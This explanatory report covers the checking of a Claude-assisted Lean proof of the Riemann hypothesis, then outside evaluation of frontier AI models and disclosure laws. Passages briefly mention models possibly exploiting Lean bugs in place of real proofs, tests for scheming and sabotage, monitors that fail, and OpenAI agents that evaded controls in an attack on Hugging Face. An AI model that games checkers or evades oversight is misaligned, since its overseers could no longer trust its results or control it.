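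Alpöge's code also proves the same statement for a family of related functions, which describe the primes in sequences with fixed steps, such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Neither result helps anyone break encryption. As MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains, a better estimate of how many primes there are does not reveal which two primes somebody multiplied to make a key.

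*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into a hard estimate and a more familiar deduction. The estimate shows that a weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value by little more than the square root of x over certain ranges of x, which can start arbitrarily far out. A nontrivial zero to the right of the critical line would violate that limit, so there are none, and by symmetry there are none to the left.

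### Four pages and 17 million lines

Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note on his personal website. He wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". The note linked to the Lean code, which fills 175,187 files and is more than 70 times as long as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

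There was also a version in ordinary language, more than 250,000 pages long, which Alpöge considered unreadable "slop" and did not post. Some reports confused it with the Lean archive. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026), for example, described the archive as 250,000 pages long.

### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how to judge a Lean proof written by AI. His four questions are whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not a different one, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

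Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the most detailed log of the first day's checks. The times below for 20 November come from his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile without errors |
| 20 November, about 18:17 | Lean's kernel accepts every file |
| 20 November, 19:05 | nanoda, a kernel written independently, accepts the complete proof |
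| 20 November, 21:19 | con-leche, another independent checker, accepts the proof and confirms that it proves the intended statements |
| 20 November, about 21:55 | lean4lean, a further checker, accepts every file |
| 21 November, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |

Sutherland also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code neither assumes what it is supposed to prove nor skips a step. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran separate checks on his university's servers and found no errors.

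No checker rejected a step of the proof, but software limits kept some from completing the check. Older versions of two checkers could not process one of the proof's definitions, though a newer version of con-leche could. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit in five files, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

The meaning of the statement was unusually easy to check. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, and it was already part of Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained library, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's code. The formal version is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because the function has no finite value there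 but Lean has to assign one.

The archive could still have contained a proof of a different statement under the same name, for example one that used an altered definition. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a file that contained the official statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved and found an exact match.

Buzzard counted about 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For other theorems, the statement is hard to check because the definitions are so long. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones.

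Bugs in Lean were a serious concern in 2026. AI models had become good at finding them, and some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead of proving it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reported that he had not seen a model do this unless somebody asked it to. But he had recently built con-leche, the checker that Sutherland used, in response to these bugs. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that, assuming ordinary set theory, it cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere.

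Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Readers don't have to rely on a summary written by Claude, because Sutherland posted the exported proof with instructions for checking it, and several programs by different people gave the same result. *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Sutherland as putting the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero".

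### Why the checking took only a day

People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, as Maier notes, and almost all of them are wrong. Even a correct proof of a famous problem usually takes years to check. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and teams of mathematicians spent about three years checking it. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees were still only 99% certain that it was correct.

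A referee has to understand an argument and fill in the steps its author left out. A Lean proof includes every step, so a computer can check it mechanically. Hales and his colleagues also produced a formal proof, but did not finish it until 2014. Claude had already written the formal proof when Alpöge announced his result, so the one day covers only the final check.

The volunteers also had recent practice. Anthropic had asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland reduced the memory needed to about 100 gigabytes, which many universities can provide. The fastest checker then took less than four minutes.

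On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who also claimed to have proved the generalised hypothesis, but without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours after the post, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

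### The model, the cost and Alpöge's guidance

Alpöge credited "Claude" without naming a version. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that it was one of Anthropic's unreleased models, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The cost does not appear to be public either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether another mathematician could buy access to the same model or what a similar project would cost. OpenAI disclosed much more about its Navier–Stokes run, including the number of agents and tokens.

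*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's account of his work with Claude. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards a comparable setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, it suggested a chain of about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. The hard estimate relies on these chains.

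Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks. It starts with a technique from OpenAI's mass release, so a competitor's proofs helped him within days of being published. Other accounts describe months of work, which probably includes his earlier projects with Claude.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports the weaker claim that his guidance mattered in this case. One guided success cannot establish whether Claude needed that guidance. Testing this would require giving the same model the problem without guidance, with a similar budget, and reporting the result.

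### Announcements by employees

Developers have often made mathematical claims through their employees. OpenAI's olympiad score first appeared in a post by Alexander Wei, who was clearly announcing a company result. Kevin Weil's mistaken post about Erdős problems also came from a personal account, but readers reasonably took it as OpenAI's view because he was a vice president.

Alpöge's announcement was more personal. He wrote it in the first person on his own website and said that he alone was responsible for not waiting longer. But Torres reports that Alpöge discussed the announcement with Anthropic's leadership and that its timing was constrained in some way, though it is unclear how. Five days later, Luke Sernau and other colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version of the proof. Anthropic does not appear to have published its own account of the model or the run.

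Journalists attributed the result to Anthropic anyway. Lee (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, called it "Anthropic's claim" when sharing the article *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis*. The summary of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited Anthropic's Claude model and did not mention Alpöge.

The proof is evidence of what an Anthropic model can do with an expert's help, whoever announced it. But the company has not stated which model was used or under what conditions, so the proof is not a capability claim of the kind found in a system card. This arrangement benefits a developer, which gets credit for a famous result without having to answer questions about the test. AGMAI's requests for the model's name, the prompts and the cost should apply equally when an employee uses the company's model and announces the result with the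 company's knowledge.

Alpöge's personal announcement has one advantage over OpenAI's anonymous manuscripts. He put his name to the proof and promised to write it up properly, so mathematicians know whom to ask about it.

The announcement also came while Anthropic's shares were trading, so an employee's claim about its models could affect their price. Lee noted that the shares fell about 12% that day, so the proof did not visibly help. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, was already discussing the announcement by 10:05 a.m. in New York, so Marcus was wrong to place it just after the market closed.

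### Headlines that went out of date in hours

Yates's subtitle, "Huge news, if true", was right at the time, 15:05 UTC, because Sutherland's computer did not finish compiling the code until an hour and a half later. Scientific American also wrote that Alpöge "claims" to have a proof, as did Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

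This caution soon became misleading. At 06:06 UTC on 21 November, Voss wrote that there had been no independent confirmation. Eight hours earlier, Sutherland had reported that two independently written kernels accepted the complete proof. Scientific American changed "claims to prove" to "proves" that day. Slashdot published *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on 21 November and *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) the next day.

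TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) still had "may" in its headline on 23 November, although the article reported that the proof had passed its checks two days earlier. Reporters usually wait months for mathematicians to judge a proof and can normally call it "claimed" until then, but in this case the word was accurate for less than a day.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

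Terence Tao ranked the Riemann proof and that day's two proofs about fluids by how well people had "digested" them. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

Mathematicians can already use the theorem, but they need to know why the method works to apply it to other problems. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so few people are likely to know all the background.

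Work on an explanation began at once. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of Claude and two competing AI tools. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. The shorter Lean proof from Sernau and his colleagues has about 76,000 lines in its compact edition, less than 1/200 of the original, and about 300,000 in an edition meant to be more readable, though that is still computer code. The shorter proof passed all of Rubinstein's checks on 26 November, so much of the original's length was unnecessary.

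The lack of a paper may also delay the $1 million prize. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 24 November the institute still listed the problem as active.

### One success without a success rate

Lean can certify a proof but cannot show how many attempts came before it. According to Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude had already made progress on a related problem in August without proving the hypothesis. It is unclear how many other approaches failed, or how many other famous problems Anthropic's staff tried. OpenAI's October release at least included the approximate number of problems attempted.

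Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. This is a reason to take this single success more seriously than earlier ones, because a problem named in advance is less likely to be one that happened to be easy for AI. The advance naming does not show how often Claude would succeed on problems of similar difficulty, or how much this success depended on Alpöge.

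Some forecasters drew strong conclusions anyway. Within days of the Riemann proof, the estimated chance on one prediction market that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether computers can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought the old figure had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

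## What outside testers may publish and what the law requires

Anyone with enough computer memory could check the Riemann proof without asking Anthropic. But to check a cyber result for an unreleased model, a tester needs the developer's permission to use the model, and the developer can set conditions on what the tester may publish. Disclosure laws only partly solve this problem, because they let companies summarise their cyber results and don't cover mathematical claims.

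### Government institutes and private testers

Two government bodies test frontier models: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Developers give them early access voluntarily. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor test their major new models before and after release.

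Both institutes write their own reports. AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra under its own name, though only after the developers had announced the models. Neither institute appears to have published its full terms of access, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer could delay a report or remove part of it.

Private testers have often left publication to the developer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the two government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) as testers. It gave assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left it to decide what was relevant. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the outside tests of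 GPT-5 covered offensive cyber skills.

Some testers also publish separately. Irregular did so for Astra, and Apollo Research keeps a public list of its findings from OpenAI's system cards. Apollo's *Scheming research* describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, so those tests did not check the model's cyber scores.

METR, a nonprofit, gets unusually deep access. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. Each company then approved the non-public information METR could disclose. METR assessed companies rather than individual models and did not time the report to any product launch, so readers could not use the report to check a particular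 announcement.

Outside testers must keep their work on unreleased models confidential before they publish anything. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model or when its tests will take place, and that they refer to the model by a codename. Developers would be unlikely to share such models without this secrecy, but it also means that a tester who sees an alarming result cannot warn the public alone.

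### Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's for its four assessors

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun working inside the company. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

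The table compares the two sets of terms. The details of Anthropic's terms come from a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). OpenAI set out its general terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), and Apollo has described its own agreement in more detail.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months (Apollo); six weeks (Transluce) |
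| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | The resources each assessment needs, within an agreed scope |
| Material held back | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Whatever falls outside the scope |
| Subject | Levels of risk, incidents and how safeguards work | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Power to stop publication | None | None, but OpenAI can request a delay |
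| Redaction | Only in categories agreed in advance, though Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Use of conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to a colleague | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing |
| Right to discuss redactions | METR can say whether it thought they were justified | Apollo can say how they affect its conclusions |

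Anthropic offers METR more, especially in access and in the limits on redaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised on 12 September. Under the rule about conversations, for example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor often fails, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research (2026), in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

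OpenAI's four assessors also have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test the company's monitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an outside check, because it will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it plans to publish some of what it learns.

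None of the four has agreed to measure cyber skill or mathematical ability. METR's role at Anthropic covers incidents and safeguards, which could include a cyberattack by one of the company's models, but does not include verifying benchmark scores. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which reviews its work on chemical and biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, whose work includes general model evaluation that might cover cyber skill. No evaluator at either company has announced that it will check mathematical claims.

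That choice of subjects suits the risks that embedded evaluators are best placed to find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because they arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Cyber tests require less access. AISI and Irregular can run theirs without watching the model being trained, although they still need the developer to let them use it early.

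### How redaction worked in practice

METR's first two publications about Anthropic after the October announcement suggest how much the terms matter. On 20 October, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers had started under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the review or remove any part of it. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after discussing the draft with the company.

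METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. After reading the unpublished version of the risk report, METR thought that some risks were higher, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It asked Anthropic to publish four of the omitted items.

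The next assessment, on 5 November, followed 11 weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, however, that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work.

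METR could still publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Readers cannot examine the missing evidence to judge which end of that range is more likely.

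For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right went beyond the categories it had announced three weeks earlier, so an older agreement probably still covered the work. The newer terms might not have changed the outcome much, because Anthropic has the final say on whether information belongs in a category. But under those terms, METR would have been free to say whether it considered each redaction justified.

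On 27 November, a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and said Anthropic was still assessing the trade-off.

Even so, the public learned something from METR's access that was missing from Anthropic's own report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was accurate as an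 estimate but made the result sound further from two than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with them. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but it accepts free use of the company's models. Its criticism of the risk report suggests that these ties have not kept it quiet. It is harder to answer Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to a government examiner.

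Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a trusted evaluator's verdict is not enough. An auditor checks a company against agreed standards, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI, and researchers need to see the evidence to debate the methods. This is less of a problem for cyber tests, because public benchmarks exist and a working exploit is easy to recognise. A tester can also publish a cyber score, the number of attempts and the conditions without revealing the attack.

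### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Governments can publish more freely when they do not rely on a developer for early access. On 23 July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Moonshot had promoted the model at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, so the results came at least six days after its public debut, too late to inform the decision to launch it. The assessment was still quick compared with AISI's Zero Energy result, which needed a new cyber range and came three months after Astra's release.

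The institutes compared Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) plots each score with a 95% confidence interval. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, apparently on this benchmark, and an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

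The gap is too large to be chance. ExploitBench tested models on 41 flaws when Anthropic reported its results in May. If each flaw counted as solved or unsolved, the interval around 32.2% would extend about 14 points either way, up to roughly 46%. The benchmark gives partial credit, which would probably narrow the interval.

Antipov (2026), in *17 из 32. «Убийца Fable 5» эпично провалил экзамен на виртуального взломщика*, put a different result in the headline, 17 out of 32. This is probably the number of steps Kimi K3 completed on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on the same range, and the first version of Mythos Preview had averaged 22. If AISI used similar settings, the headline's "epic failure" is too harsh, because Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6.

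The assessment named the Chinese model, Kimi K3, but not the US models behind the 76.2% average. The institutes may have withheld the names because they had tested those models under agreements with their developers, though the reason is not public. Readers could see how far Kimi K3 was behind the US group but could not use the average to check any US company's claims.

On 24 October, Moonshot introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company planned to publish the model's weights. Once people can run a model on their own computers, its developer can no longer filter their requests, so reducing the ability itself matters more than it would for Astra. Published weights also let outsiders test whether the reduction worked. Irene Solaiman of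 Hugging Face said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that reproducing a test may require the weights.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has the most detailed public disclosure rules in the United States. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), uses the same revenue threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

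| Law | In force | What large developers must publish | What else they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of its release | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
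| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar disclosures | Undergo an annual independent audit from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Give regulators technical documentation on request; for the riskiest models, also assess risks and report serious incidents |

Under SB 53, the report on a new model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

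The law limits catastrophic risk to the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack on that scale counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. That part of the definition does not apply if the model only helps a human hacker write exploits, even very effective ones.

The European Union also has a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's serious risks, including cyberattacks, around the time they put the model on the market. They publish a summary only if doing so is needed to assess or reduce those risks, so regulators can receive much more information than the public does.

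### What the laws would have compelled

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to tell the public about the model's cyber skill at that point. The company only had to send summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use to the state, every three months unless it set another reasonable schedule.

The position changed on 7 April, when Anthropic gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners. Under SB 53, making a model available to others counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The partners were using Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so this was probably a deployment even though the model was not on general sale. Anthropic therefore probably had to publish a summary of its risk assessments that day. Its 244-page system card went far beyond a summary.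 SB 53 did not require Anthropic to give benchmark scores, count the flaws it had found or publish hashes of its unpublished reports.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report on Astra until the model's release on 3 September, so the company could legally have said nothing about Astra's cyber skill on 7 August or 1 September. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could not legally have dismissed in public a danger it had found in its own tests. OpenAI must also publish and explain any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, which would apply to the revision of the Preparedness Framework that it announced in August.

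The incident rules are harder to apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Most kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 involve injury, death or catastrophic harm, none of which occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents evaded controls, but it is debatable whether they met the rest of that definition. If they did, OpenAI had until 4 August to notify California, counting from 20 July, when it connected the attack to its agents. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have expired on 23 July.

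Those reports go to officials, and SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. From 2027, the state publishes only anonymised summaries each year. The law also does not require a developer to tell the victim, so it would not have shortened the 84 days that the Australian government waited to hear that the Medicare portal had been accessed, even if that access counted as an incident.

These laws would have required developers to disclose almost nothing about a mathematical claim. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53, so OpenAI did not have to name the model, publish its prompts or report how many problems it had failed to solve. The ban on misleading statements applies only to catastrophic risk and how developers manage it, so it would not cover a post like Kevin Weil's about ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Ordinary laws against misleading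 investors or customers still apply, but they do not set standards for announcing a proof. The EU's rules go slightly further, because the technical documentation for the riskiest models must include evaluation results, which could cover mathematics, but developers give that documentation to regulators and do not have to publish it.

### Proposals for approval before release

Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

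Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If it had been in force, OpenAI would presumably have needed permission to launch Astra on 3 September. The approval requirement would not have covered the stronger model that solved Navier–Stokes five days later, because OpenAI had kept that model internal. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could cover internal models because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

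Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay for them and how to protect their access and independence.
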